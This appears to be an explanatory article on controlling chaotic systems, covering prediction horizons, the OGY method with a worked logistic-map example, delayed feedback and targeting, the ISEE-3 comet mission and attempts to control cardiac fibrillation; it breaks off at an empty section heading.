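# Steering Chaotic and Turbulent Systems: The Record of Cloud Seeding, Plasma Control and Chaos Control

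## Chaos, turbulence and what it takes to steer them

Some physical systems follow fixed laws but are hard to forecast far ahead because small disturbances in them grow quickly. The weather is the best-known example. Others include the electrical activity of a fibrillating heart, some lasers and electronic circuits, and plasma, the gas of charged particles in which fusion takes place. Since the 1940s, scientists, governments and companies have tried to steer such systems to draw rain from clouds, weaken hurricanes, restore a heartbeat or keep a plasma away from the walls of its container. Their results range from reliable success to decades of trials without a clear effect.

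Two fields help explain that range. Dynamical systems theory describes how a system's state changes over time under fixed rules. Control theory deals with what an operator can do to influence those changes, given the available measurements and ways of acting on the system.

### Chaos and the growth of small errors

Chaos is irregular motion that arises from a system's own fixed laws, without any element of chance, and in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Dubé and Després (2000), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, add that the motion never settles into a steady state or a repeating cycle.

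A one-line rule can produce chaos. The logistic map repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with r·x·(1 − x), and Dubé and Després report chaotic motion in it for values of r from about 3.57 to 4. With r = 4, runs that start at 0.3 and 0.3001 reach 0.088 and 0.086 after five steps. After twelve steps they are at 0.55 and 0.15, and the second run is useless for forecasting the first.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which a small difference between two states grows. A starting difference of δ₀ becomes roughly δ₀·e^(λt) after a time t. The time a small difference takes to double, called the doubling time, is ln 2 divided by λ. In the logistic map with r = 4, differences double about once per step on average. Twelve doublings multiply a difference of 0.0001 by 4,096, which accounts for the gap of about 0.4 between the two runs.

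This growth is limited in many chaotic systems because they settle into a limited set of states, the attractor, and then keep moving within it. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the standard example in 1963, a model of convection with only three variables. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* describes how the model's state circles one of two lobes for a while, switches to the other, and keeps alternating erratically. Two nearly identical states can soon end up on opposite lobes, but neither leaves the attractor. For the weather, the attractor is the climate, meaning all the weather patterns that have some chance of occurring.

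### The prediction horizon

The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecast stays useful, given the error in the starting measurement. It follows from the growth law in two steps. Suppose a forecaster measures the present state with an error δ₀ and can tolerate an error of Δ. The forecast fails at the time T when the grown error reaches the tolerated one:

δ₀·e^(λT) = Δ

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

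T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀), that is, T = (1/λ) · ln(tolerated error / initial error).

*Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* gives the same formula and points out that the two errors enter only through a logarithm, so the Lyapunov exponent largely fixes the horizon. Better measurement therefore extends the horizon only slowly. If the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerated error, the horizon is about ten doubling times, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Instruments a thousand times better would cut the initial error to a millionth of the tolerated error and extend the horizon to about twenty doubling times, and each further thousandfold improvement would add about ten more.

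The formula is a rule of thumb. The review *Predictability* describes it as too naive for realistic systems, partly because λ is an average over the whole motion and partly because it applies only to very small differences. The rate of growth at a particular moment can be much higher or lower. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024), the climate physicist Tim Palmer illustrates this with two clusters of starting states in Lorenz's model. One hardly spreads at all, while for the other, which starts almost midway between the lobes, prediction fails completely. Meteorologists estimate which situation they face by running an ensemble forecast, typically about fifty forecasts from slightly different starting states. This unevenness also matters for control, because the same push will achieve far more at some moments than at others.

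### Turbulence

Turbulence is irregular flow with eddies of many sizes. It is chaotic, with very many interacting variables, and it has no single doubling time for errors. Palmer recounts Lorenz's 1972 observation that errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Because the scales interact, an error in the eddies eventually spoils the forecast of the low-pressure system.

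Better measurement therefore extends the forecast horizon even less than the formula implies. Suppose that finer observations resolve eddies half as large as before, and that errors at the new scale double twice as fast. The improvement then adds only half the original horizon. The next halving adds a quarter and the one after that an eighth. Since the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, on this argument weather prediction could reach at most twice the original horizon, however fine the observations become. This is a scaling argument, and Palmer does not present it as a proved property of the equations of fluid flow. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* uses a different argument to reach a compatible conclusion, that in turbulence the horizon may be unrelated to the Lyapunov exponent.

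The doubling time that matters for control is therefore that of the variable someone wants to steer. A flow's overall shape may change slowly enough to correct even when its fastest eddies change too quickly to track.

### Small pushes, and the disturbances nobody measured

Small pushes to a chaotic system grow just as small errors do. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) starts its review from this point. In a system that is not chaotic, a push must generally be about as large as the motion it is meant to alter. In a chaotic system, a well-chosen tiny push can in principle direct the system to any desired part of its attractor. A push one thousandth the size of the intended change is enough if it is made ten doubling times in advance. The leverage, which is the ratio of the change to the push, doubles with every doubling time the operator can wait.

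However, the operator knows the state at the moment of the push only to within the measurement error δ₀, and that error grows at the same rate as the effect of the push. Waiting longer makes the effect larger but no easier to separate from the error. A single push therefore has a predictable result only if it is larger than δ₀. A smaller push will still change the future, perhaps enormously, but the operator can't predict in which direction.

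No one can shield a system from every disturbance. According to course notes at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL), the gravitational pull of one electron at the edge of the universe would completely change the paths of molecules in a large collection of room-temperature air after about sixty collisions.

An open-loop intervention, a push chosen in advance and not corrected by later measurements, is fully exposed to this problem. Feedback control avoids much of it because the operator repeatedly measures the system and corrects it, which leaves errors little time to grow. Suppose the measurements are good to one part in a thousand and come once per doubling time. The error then grows to about two parts in a thousand between measurements, and a push of roughly that size cancels it. If the measurements come only every ten doubling times, the error reaches full size before it is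 measured, and only a full-sized push will undo it. Balancing a broom on an open palm works the same way. The broom is unstable rather than chaotic, but in both cases control can succeed where long-range prediction fails, because the person in control needs a forecast only as far as the next correction.

To use feedback, the operator has to know how the system responds to a push. Boccaletti and colleagues describe a learning period in which experimenters test that response before they begin to control. The operator also needs an actuator, the device or substance that does the pushing, such as a magnet coil or silver iodide. The actuator must have enough control authority, which is how much the available actuators can change the variables that matter, compared with the system's own forces. High leverage does not make up for a lack of control authority. According to the PPPL notes, butterflies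 cannot make it snow in New York in July, but they might shift a rainy day from the 30th to the 28th, or change the number of rainy days from seven to six. Small pushes select among the states on an attractor, while moving the attractor itself takes a lasting change in the forces on the system.

### Three different goals

People use the word "control" for at least three goals, which make quite different demands.

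The most literal goal is to hold the system on one exact path. This requires frequent feedback, since any deviation starts to double at once. The force required depends heavily on the path. If the system would follow the path unaided when nothing disturbed it, the corrections can become very small, as in the laboratory method of stabilising unstable orbits. On any other path, the actuator has to supply force for as long as the operator wants the system to stay there.

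A second goal is to change the statistics of the motion, such as bringing more rain over a season or fewer violent storms. An open-loop intervention can do this if it reliably shifts the odds, because the operator does not need a particular state on a particular day. The problem is then to prove that the intervention worked. As ThatsMaths notes, there is only one atmosphere, and after disturbing it we cannot know how it would have evolved if left alone. A cloud that rains after treatment might have rained anyway. Evidence has to come from many treated and untreated cases, preferably assigned at random, and smaller effects require more cases.

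The third goal is to hold a boundary or an average steady while the interior stays irregular. An operator can keep the outline of a plasma in place without tracking the eddies inside it. Only the boundary or average has to be measurable and change slowly enough to correct, so this kind of control can work even when almost every other detail of the system is unpredictable. Success at this goal is not evidence that the operator could also have controlled the eddies.

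Because of this distinction, a method that holds a device with three variables on a chosen orbit may be of little use for a fluid, where many disturbances grow at the same time in different places. Boccaletti and colleagues, writing after a decade of successful laboratory experiments, still considered the control of patterns in spatially extended systems an open question.

### Von Neumann's hope

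The idea that instability might be an opportunity is older than most of this theory and is usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose interest in controlling the weather is well documented. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*, he called leading scientists to a meeting in Princeton at the end of 1945, where they agreed that deliberate weather modification might be possible. On January 9, 1946, he met the chief of the US Weather Bureau, his senior staff and several military meteorologists in Washington. The Weather Guys' *When was the use of computers for weather prediction first considered?* (2021) describes this as the first meeting on forecasting by computer. Control was also on the agenda. According to a history quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *January 9, 1946* (2026), von Neumann and the television pioneer Vladimir Zworykin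 proposed that the planned computer might forecast and "ultimately control the weather".

The famous statement of von Neumann's hope, "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control," is the physicist Freeman Dyson's description of the idea rather than a quotation. MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, lists the line among von Neumann's own sayings, and Dubé and Després print it under his name with the date "circa 1950" and no source. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces it to page 182 of Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions*, in which Dyson recalled, decades later, a talk that von Neumann had given in Princeton around 1950. In a later retelling, Dyson described von Neumann as speaking of stable and unstable regions of the atmosphere instead of processes.

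In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann predicted that intervention in the weather and climate would probably come within a few decades, and that hurricanes "might be corrected or at least depressed". He proposed large interventions rather than small nudges. They would change how much sunlight the Earth retains, for instance by spreading thin layers of coloured matter over ice fields, at a cost comparable to that of building a railway system. He named prediction of the effects as the main difficulty and expected science to overcome it soon. In print, then, he expected control to follow from prediction. We have only Dyson's memory as evidence that he also held the bolder idea of controlling exactly those processes that are too unstable to predict.

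Dyson reported the idea but rejected it. In his 1985 Gifford Lectures, quoted by Dubé and Després, he argued that chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable, because a small disturbance leads only to another chaotic motion. That is a fair account of a single uncorrected push, but it overlooks feedback. From 1990 onwards, experiments on simple devices showed that repeated small corrections can hold a chaotic system in a regular motion. Dubé and Després concluded that von Neumann's dream had become reality. That was true for these devices, but von Neumann's subject was the atmosphere, which has vastly more variables, far sparser measurements and much stronger forces for any actuator to compete with.

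Whether an attempt at control resembles the laboratory device or the atmosphere is something its practical details can settle. Five questions bring them out:

- What did the operators measure, and did it include the variable they wanted to change?
- How often did they measure and correct, counted in doubling times of that variable?
- What actuator did they use, and how did its control authority compare with the system's own forces?
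- Were they trying to hold an exact path, to change the statistics, or to keep a boundary or average steady?
- How did they judge success, and what did they know about what would have happened without the intervention?

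## Holding a chaotic laboratory device on a chosen orbit

Attempts to hold a chaotic system on one exact path have worked best in laboratory devices with only a few variables. Most of these attempts rely on unstable periodic orbits, which are repeating motions that the system could follow forever but leaves after the slightest disturbance. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many of these orbits. The system drifts close to one, nearly repeats itself for a few cycles, moves away and later comes close to another.

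Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, proposed choosing one of these orbits and holding the system on it with small changes to a single adjustable parameter, such as a voltage or a magnetic field. They argued that chaos can be useful, because a chaotic device offers many orbits and the operator can switch between them without rebuilding anything. Fradkov and Evans (2002), in *Control of Chaos*, credit this paper with starting the field, which had produced more than 2,700 journal articles by 2000.

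### The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke

The method, usually known as OGY, begins with a period of observation and testing. Control comes afterwards. The operator takes these steps:

1. Record the state once per cycle, always at the same stage of the cycle. The continuous motion becomes a sequence of points. An orbit that repeats after one cycle appears as a single recurring point, the fixed point, and an orbit that repeats after two cycles appears as two alternating points. If only one quantity is measurable, its present value and a few earlier values can stand in for the full state.
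2. Search the record for a state to which the system almost returned one cycle later. An unstable periodic orbit probably passes close by.
3. Collect the occasions on which the system came near that state, and fit a linear rule to what it did next. The fit gives the position of the fixed point and two directions through it. Deviations along the stable direction shrink from cycle to cycle, and deviations along the unstable direction grow.
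4. Change the parameter slightly and measure how far the fixed point moves.
5. Return the parameter to its normal value and wait until the system comes near the fixed point by itself.
6. Change the parameter for one cycle, by just enough to make the next state fall on the stable direction. The system's own motion then carries it towards the fixed point. Noise and errors in the fit will push it off again, so repeat the correction every cycle.

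None of these steps requires equations for the device. The Caltech course notes *Controlling Chaos* give the size of the correction as

δpₙ = [λᵤ / (λᵤ − 1)] · (fᵤ · δxₙ) / (fᵤ · g)

where

- δpₙ is the change in the parameter during cycle n;
- δxₙ is the deviation of the sampled state from the fixed point, written as a vector;
- λᵤ is the factor by which a deviation along the unstable direction multiplies in one cycle, with a size greater than 1;
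- fᵤ is a vector that picks out the part of a deviation lying along the unstable direction and ignores the part along the stable one;
- g is the distance and direction in which the fixed point moves per unit change in the parameter.

To derive the formula, let u be the unstable part of the deviation, fᵤ · δxₙ, and let G be the unstable part of the fixed point's movement per unit change in the parameter, fᵤ · g. A nudge δp moves the fixed point by G·δp along the unstable direction, and the state's distance from the moved point in that direction is then multiplied by λᵤ. The unstable part of the next deviation from the original fixed point is therefore G·δp + λᵤ(u − G·δp), and setting it to zero gives the formula. When λᵤ is positive, the nudge places the fixed point just beyond the state, so the instability pushes the state back toward the original fixed point. If G is zero, changing the parameter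 cannot correct the unstable part of the deviation, and the operator must find another parameter.

The operator also sets a maximum nudge, p_max. Whenever the formula asks for more than that, the parameter stays at its normal value and the system continues to wander. A smaller maximum therefore means a longer wait. Ott and colleagues derived how the average waiting time τ grows as the maximum shrinks:

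τ ∝ p_max^(−γ), with γ = 1 + ½ · ln|λᵤ| / ln(1/|λₛ|)

Here λₛ is the factor by which deviations along the stable direction shrink in each cycle. They tested this on the Hénon map, a two-variable rule often used as a test case for chaos, with 128 random starting states. The waits followed the predicted trend, with irregularities they attributed to the attractor's fractal structure. For this map, γ is about 1.18, so making the maximum nudge ten times smaller makes the average wait about fifteen times longer.

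### A worked example

The logistic map, which replaces x with r·x·(1 − x), has only one variable, so every quantity in the method is easy to calculate. At r = 3.9, x varies chaotically between about 0.095 and 0.975. The fixed point is x* = 1 − 1/r = 0.7436. The slope of the map there is 2 − r = −1.9, so a small deviation changes sign and grows 1.9-fold at every step. With one variable there is no stable direction to aim for, so the nudge has to return the state to the fixed point itself.

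The adjustable parameter is r. Raising it by δr for one step raises the next value of x by x*(1 − x*)·δr, or 0.1907·δr. This has to cancel −1.9 times the present deviation, so

δr = (1.9 / 0.1907) · (x − x*) ≈ 9.97 · (x − x*)

The general formula gives the same result, since λᵤ/(λᵤ − 1) is 0.655 and g is 1/r², or 0.0657.

Suppose that x has reached 0.7466, which is 0.0030 above the fixed point. Without control, the next three deviations would be −0.0058, 0.0108 and −0.0210. The formula gives a nudge of 0.030, so the operator sets r to 3.93 for one step. The next value of x is 0.7435, less than 0.0001 from the fixed point, and the next nudge is only about 0.0008 in size.

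If the operator limits nudges to 0.05, control can start only when x is within 0.05/9.97, or about 0.005, of the fixed point. This window is 0.01 wide in a range 0.88 wide, so if the motion visited every part of the range equally often, it would land in the window about once in 90 steps. The real motion visits some parts more often than others, but the average wait is still of the order of a hundred steps. In a map with one variable, according to Boccaletti and colleagues, the wait is inversely proportional to the maximum nudge, so a limit of 0.005 would raise it to about a thousand steps. Individual waits follow an exponential distribution, in which about one in twenty lasts more than three times the average.

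Noise sets a lower limit on the size of the window. Suppose a random disturbance shifts x at every step. Each nudge cancels the previous deviation but not the new disturbance, so the remaining deviation roughly equals that disturbance. The next nudge can correct a deviation below 0.005. A disturbance of 0.01 would require a nudge of 0.1, twice the permitted maximum, so control would lapse and the operator would have to wait another hundred steps or so for the system to return.

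Control fails abruptly as the disturbances grow. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001, one exceeds the window less than once in a million steps. With a standard deviation of 0.0025, this happens about every 22 steps, and the system spends most of its time out of control. Ott and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they added noise to the Hénon map. The state stayed near the fixed point apart from occasional bursts of chaos, which became more frequent as they raised the noise.

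### The magnetoelastic ribbon and other early experiments

William Ditto, S. N. Rauseo and Mark Spano ran the first experimental test of the method in 1990. Boccaletti and colleagues describe the apparatus, which was built around a metal ribbon 100 mm long, 3 mm wide and 25 micrometres thick. The ribbon's stiffness changes considerably with small changes in a magnetic field. The experimenters clamped the bottom 35 mm and left the rest free to sway. Coils around the ribbon compensated for the Earth's magnetic field. The experimenters then applied a field with a steady part of 0.112 oersted and an alternating part of 2.050 oersted, oscillating 0.85 times a second. Under this field the ribbon swayed chaotically, and an optical sensor pointed near its base measured the displacement.

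Ditto and his colleagues recorded the displacement once per cycle of the field, about every 1.2 seconds. They plotted each reading against the next for 2,350 cycles and looked for fixed points, where the two readings were equal, which marked an orbit of one cycle. They made small changes to the steady part of the field to see how the fixed point moved, then used the steady field as the control parameter. The computer calculated each correction in only about a thousandth of an oscillation.

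The experimenters held the ribbon on the one-cycle orbit for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours, with nudges of at most 9%. They also held it on a two-cycle orbit under the same limit and could switch between the two at will. Success was easy to judge because an uncontrolled ribbon leaves an unstable orbit within a few cycles, so chance could not explain a run of that length. The experimenters could also turn the control off and watch the chaos return.

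Other groups soon controlled quite different devices, often by simpler means. E. R. Hunt used an electronic circuit built around a diode and measured only the peaks of the current. Whenever a peak fell inside a chosen window, the circuit received a correction proportional to the peak's distance from the desired value. Corrections of about 0.5% held short orbits, and corrections of about 10% held orbits as long as 21 cycles. The larger corrections noticeably distorted the orbits, so the circuit no longer followed quite its natural motion.

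Researchers next held a chemical reaction on a one-cycle orbit for 1,700 seconds and later on a two-cycle orbit for 2,100 seconds. In a ring of fluid heated from below, the flow normally reverses direction at irregular intervals, but feedback to the heater stopped the reversals. Researchers also tried a variant of the method on rabbit heart muscle.

On a very unstable orbit, one correction per cycle is not enough because errors grow too large between corrections. Ritz and colleagues (1997), in *Chaos Control with Adjustable Control Times*, extended OGY so that the operator can correct as often within each cycle as the orbit's instability requires. They tried the extension on a bronze ribbon.

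### Feedback without a map of the orbit

In 1992 the Lithuanian physicist Kestutis Pyragas proposed a method that dispenses with most of the preparation. It applies a continuous correction to one of the system's variables:

u(t) = K · [x(t − T) − x(t)]

Here x(t) is the measured variable, T is the period of the desired orbit, K is the strength of the feedback and u(t) is the push. The controller compares the variable with its value one period earlier and pushes it towards that earlier value. If the system is exactly on the orbit, the two values are equal and the push is zero. The operator has to know T, which can be found from a record of the uncontrolled motion, and find a suitable K, usually by trial. The calculation does not use the orbit's position or its stable and unstable directions.

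Delayed feedback suits fast devices because a delayed copy of a signal can replace the computer. Boccaletti and colleagues describe an experiment on a diode circuit running at about 10.3 million cycles per second, where an OGY controller would have had less than a tenth of a microsecond to measure the state and calculate a nudge. Delayed feedback has also worked on lasers and chemical reactions. In *A Study on Delayed Feedback Control of Magneto-Elastic Chaos*, Hikihara (1995) used it to hold unstable periodic orbits in a magnetoelastic system similar to the original ribbon.

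Predicting when delayed feedback will work is harder, because the push depends on what the system was doing throughout the previous period, which gives the controlled system many more variables than the original one. Fradkov and Evans noted that until shortly before their survey, researchers had only simulations and experiments to show where the method succeeds and fails. They also complained that most authors in the field supported their conclusions with computer simulations and very few had rigorous results.

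### Targeting

Both methods take effect only near the chosen orbit, and the system can take a long time to get there. Targeting shortens the wait by using the growth of small differences to bring the system to a chosen state. The operator works out where each permitted nudge would lead after several steps and chooses one that leads to that state.

In the logistic map at r = 3.9, a nudge to r of up to 0.05 can raise or lower the next value of x by roughly 0.01, so the operator can choose a next value from an interval about 0.02 wide. Differences grow about 1.6-fold per step on average. After about eight steps, the interval has stretched across most of the attractor, and some nudge within the limit will have brought x to the fixed point. Waiting for x to come near the fixed point on its own would have taken about a hundred steps. The advantage of targeting increases as the permitted nudges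 shrink, because making them ten times smaller multiplies the wait by ten but adds only about five steps to the targeting.

In *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*, Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) reported the first experimental demonstration of targeting, in which they quickly brought a chaotic system from an arbitrary starting state to a desired state it could reach. Targeting requires more knowledge than holding an orbit, because the operator needs a model that is accurate along the whole route, not only near one point. A long route also needs further corrections on the way, because measurement errors grow too.

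### ISEE-3 and the comet

The standard example of chaos control outside the laboratory is older than the theory. In 1985, NASA's third International Sun-Earth Explorer (ISEE-3) became the first spacecraft to visit a comet, using small engine burns and the Moon's gravity to get there. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott and Spano, 1995), a review of chaos control, cites a paper on its trajectory. daviddarling.info's *International Cometary Explorer* goes further, calling ISEE-3 the first spacecraft "steered by chaotic control".

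ISEE-3 spent its first four years in a halo orbit, a loop around a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth in the direction of the Sun. *Halo-orbit formulation for the ISEE-3 mission* explains that the planners had calculated this path as a periodic solution of the three-body equations. The orbit is unstable, and deviations from it double roughly every 16 days. According to eoPortal's *ISEE-3*, the controllers made fifteen corrections in four years, on average 82 days apart, or about five doubling times. The corrections changed the spacecraft's speed by a total of 30 metres per second, about 2 metres per second each. Dunham, Folta and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Third International Sun-Earth Explorer, the First Halo Orbiter* that critics later faulted the mission's designer, Robert Farquhar, for using more fuel than necessary. Farquhar replied that he had chosen a reliable way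 to cancel the unstable part of the motion because nobody had flown such a mission before.

Farquhar also realised that very small burns could send the spacecraft from the halo orbit to entirely different destinations. It left the orbit in June 1982. The route to comet Giacobini-Zinner took fifteen burns, only four of them planned in advance, and five passes by the Moon, according to the Astronautix entry *ISEE 3*. Brandt writes in *The International Cometary Explorer (ICE) Mission to Comets Giacobini-Zinner and Halley* that the last pass, only 120 kilometres above the lunar surface, flung the spacecraft out of the Earth-Moon system. It flew through the comet's tail on 11 September 1985.

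Good tracking made this possible. *Trajectory determination support and analysis for ISEE-3 from halo orbit to escape* (1984) gives errors of 0.1 to 10 kilometres in position and 0.3 to 2 centimetres per second in speed. A burn of one metre per second was therefore at least fifty times larger than the uncertainty in speed, and the controllers could predict its effect far ahead.

The Caltech notes *Controlling Chaos* give a strict definition of chaos control for checking the popular claim. Under this definition, the controller holds the system on an unstable orbit that already exists within the attractor. It uses the structure of the motion near that orbit and applies small feedback signals, which fade to the noise level once control is established.

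The control of ISEE-3 during its four years in the halo orbit meets most of this definition. The orbit was a natural one, and controllers used tracking data to make small corrections that cancelled its unstable component. But a spacecraft coasting almost without friction has no attractor to settle on, and rocket burns put ISEE-3 into the halo orbit, whereas controllers using the OGY method would have waited for it to come near the orbit by chance.

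The flight to the comet was not chaos control in the strict sense, because the spacecraft did not hold any orbit. It was closer to targeting, though the Moon's gravity supplied much of the change in course. The engineers also had advantages that few operators of chaotic systems have: precisely known equations, weak disturbances and weeks to plan each correction. *International Cometary Explorer* attributes the choice of route to a shortage of fuel, but Brandt, writing before the encounter, judged the remaining manoeuvres well within the spacecraft's fuel capacity. *Data-Driven Stabilisation of Unstable Periodic Orbits of the Three-Body Problem* (2025) studies how to hold such orbits with methods that learn from data.

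### The limits of small nudges

Like other methods that use small pushes, OGY only selects among motions the system already has. Ott and colleagues did not expect it to create orbits very different from the existing ones.

*Chaos and Parrondo's paradox* (2026) qualifies this a little. It describes a controller for a simulation of Lorenz's three-variable model, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). At any moment the controller could either do nothing or raise one parameter by 1%. A permanent increase would have left the model at least as chaotic as before. But by timing its switches between the two settings, the controller produced a stable periodic orbit that the original model does not have. It had to keep switching to maintain the orbit, so in effect it had made a slightly different system.

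OGY also needs a device that hardly changes over time, because the fitted directions and fixed point describe the device as it was during the learning period. In the worked example, a drift in r from 3.9 to 4.0 would move the fixed point by 0.0064, which is more than the 0.005 within which control can start. An operator who did not notice would be correcting towards the wrong point. Boccaletti and colleagues report, for example, that Rajarshi Roy's group steadied a chaotic laser but, at high output, lost control whenever they changed a setting such as the pump power. In later experiments, adjusting the controller step by step as the power rose kept the output stable up to three times the threshold at which the laser starts to work.

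Learning may make controllers less dependent on careful tuning. Fosbøl (2026), in *Graph-Convolutional Reinforcement Learning for Finite-Time Stabilization of a Chaotic Chua Circuit*, used reinforcement learning to choose the settings of a controller for a Chua circuit, a simple chaotic electronic circuit. A conventional control law, which allows for errors in the model and outside disturbances, stabilised the circuit, and the learning algorithm could choose only settings within the range that the stability theory permits.

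The most serious difficulty is the number of unstable directions. Ott and colleagues expected similar methods to work for systems with any number of variables. According to the Caltech notes, a single parameter can usually control several unstable directions if it affects all of them. Boccaletti and colleagues show this in a simulation of two linked rotating rods that receive regular kicks, a system with four variables and two positive Lyapunov exponents. The controller varied only the strength of the kicks, by up to about 11%, and held the rods at one unstable fixed point after another.

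The wait, however, grows very quickly with the number of unstable directions. Small nudges work only when the state is close to the orbit along every unstable direction at once. If it is close enough along any one direction in one cycle out of a hundred, and the directions are independent, it will be close along two of them in one cycle out of 10,000 and along five in one out of ten billion. The learning period also gets longer, because the operator needs many close approaches to fit the linear rule and has more coefficients to estimate. Targeting can shorten the wait, but only with a model of the full motion, which is also harder to obtain when there are many variables.

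Learned controllers may avoid this problem, since they need not wait for the system to come close to the target orbit or start from a fitted map of one orbit. *Hyperfastrl* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to chaotic partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary across space and time, aiming to control a family of them with one controller.

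## Calming electrical turbulence in the heart

The number of unstable directions became a practical problem when researchers took chaos control from laboratory devices to the heart. Heart muscle consists of many coupled cells, and during fibrillation different parts of it behave irregularly in different ways at the same time. Methods that steer the tissue towards one orbit have steadied small pieces of it but have rarely stopped fibrillation in a whole heart. Electric fields that act on all the tissue at once can stop fibrillation without tracking the motion.

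### How rotating waves become fibrillation

The heart is an excitable medium, in which a small push, if strong enough, can set off a large response. The response is an electrical wave that travels from cell to cell and makes the muscle contract. Glass, in *Dynamics of Cardiac Arrhythmias* (1996), explains that after a wave passes, the tissue has a refractory period during which no second wave can start. In a normal beat, the wave crosses the atria (the upper chambers), then the ventricles (the main pumping chambers), and dies out when it has no excitable tissue left to enter.

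A wave that returns to recovered tissue can keep going. In 1913 the physiologist George Mines cut a ring of muscle from a dog's heart and stimulated one point rapidly until a pulse circulated around the ring. Cutting the ring stopped the pulse. In 1946 Norbert Wiener and Arturo Rosenblueth worked out that a pulse moving at speed u around a ring of circumference L returns after a time L/u and can persist if that time is longer than the refractory period.

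An electrical wave in a sheet of muscle can circulate without a ring by curling into a rotating spiral. Researchers have observed such spirals on intact rabbit hearts with voltage-sensitive dyes. Shajahan, Nayak and Pandit (2009), in *Spiral-Wave Turbulence and Its Control in the Presence of Inhomogeneities*, associate rotating waves with ventricular tachycardia, an abnormally fast rhythm. When these waves break up, the tachycardia turns into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart can no longer pump blood and the patient dies in about two and a half minutes without treatment. Atrial fibrillation is usually not life-threatening, but it raises the risk of stroke.

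When the waves break up, the number of unstable directions increases. The magnetoelastic ribbon had one, which the experimenters could correct with one magnetic field. In fibrillating muscle, each fragment of a wave can turn, break or collide with another, and distant regions vary almost independently. Aron, Luther and Parlitz (2025), in *Success rates of simulated multi-pulse defibrillation protocols are sensitive to application timing*, note that correlations in fibrillation decay exponentially in space and time. If each independent region adds at least one unstable direction, the number of unstable directions grows with the amount of tissue.

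This rules out waiting for the heart to approach a chosen orbit by itself. In the simulations by Aron and his colleagues, fibrillation has a dominant time scale of about 130 milliseconds. At that pace, the 10,000-cycle wait in the earlier example with two unstable directions would last about 22 minutes, far longer than the patient could survive.

### Chaos control in a piece of rabbit heart

William Ditto and Mark Spano, who had controlled the ribbon, joined Alan Garfinkel and James Weiss to try a similar method on living tissue. In *Controlling Cardiac Chaos* (Garfinkel and colleagues, 1992), they kept part of the wall between the ventricles of a rabbit's heart alive at 37°C by pumping an oxygenated solution through its artery. They added ouabain, a drug that overloads heart cells with calcium, sometimes together with adrenaline. The tissue began to beat spontaneously, at first regularly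 and then in patterns that repeated every two or more beats. In about 85% of preparations, the beating finally became highly irregular for up to several minutes before the electrical activity stopped for good.

The experimenters plotted each interval between beats against the previous one. The points formed an extended structure rather than a few isolated dots or a shapeless cloud, which the experimenters took as a sign of chaos. The plot also contained an unstable fixed point, which corresponded to a perfectly steady beat. Near this point, long and short intervals alternated, and the difference between them grew from beat to beat.

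The OGY method shifts the fixed point by changing a parameter, but the experimenters found no parameter affecting the whole preparation that they could change quickly enough, so they shifted the state instead. After a learning period of 5 to 60 seconds, a computer waited for the intervals to come close to the fixed point and predicted the time of the next natural beat. It then triggered that beat early with a 3-millisecond electrical pulse. The computer used the OGY formula, with its sign reversed, to calculate how much to shorten the interval so that the state would land on the stable direction. It could never lengthen an interval directly, because triggering a beat can only make it come sooner.

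Control succeeded in 8 of 11 runs. The beating usually settled into a pattern that repeated every three beats. It never reached the steady one-beat rhythm at the fixed point, because the corrections seldom landed exactly on the stable direction. When the experimenters switched the controller off, the irregular beating returned.

To test whether ordinary pacing would produce the same result, Garfinkel and his colleagues also delivered stimuli at a fixed rate. This never restored a regular rhythm and often made the irregularity worse. In one preparation they used 75 stimuli a minute, almost exactly the average rate during chaos control, and it had no effect. Irregular stimuli also failed, as did the controller when they deliberately spoiled its settings. On average, the working controller stimulated no more than one beat in three. The timing of the stimuli therefore seems to have mattered,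 although the paper does not give the number of runs in which they made these comparisons.

It is less certain that the tissue was chaotic. *Progress toward controlling in vivo fibrillating sheep atria* (Gauthier, Hall and colleagues, 2002) cites work by David Christini and James Collins suggesting that the same method can control systems driven by random influences, so the method's success is weak evidence of chaos. The relevance to patients was also unclear, since only a lethal dose of such a drug would be likely to cause such a severe arrhythmia in a person.

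### One electrode in a whole heart

Ditto and colleagues (2000), in *Control of human atrial fibrillation*, then tried chaos control on real fibrillation. They induced atrial fibrillation in patients and used the method to make the electrical activity at one place in the right atrium slower and more regular. According to Gauthier and his colleagues, the method reduced the wide variation between beats, but the experimenters had too few sensors to tell how much of the atrium they controlled. The method rarely ended the fibrillation.

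Gauthier's group addressed the lack of sensors by placing a grid of 324 electrodes on the right atrium of anaesthetised sheep. Their controller read one electrode and stimulated through another to make each interval between activations equal to the one before. This method resembles Pyragas's delayed feedback. Only one of 80 trials in two animals showed a noticeable fall in the local activation rate. The controller often stimulated tissue that was still refractory and could not respond. The experimenters could not determine whether a better protocol would have worked or whether a single site can never control fibrillation.

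Feedback worked better on rhythms with simpler dynamics. Christini and colleagues used a related method in human hearts to suppress an alternating rhythm in the atrioventricular node, which connects the atria to the ventricles. The node is electrically close to a one-dimensional pathway, so one well-timed stimulus can affect everything that passes through it.

Faster pacing from a single electrode does not solve the problem either. *Mechanisms of vortices termination in the cardiac muscle* explains that pacing the heart faster than a wave rotates can remove the wave, and doctors use this against the slower tachycardias. But at the high frequencies of ventricular fibrillation, waves from the electrode no longer spread through all of the uneven tissue.

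### Clearing the waves with weak pulses

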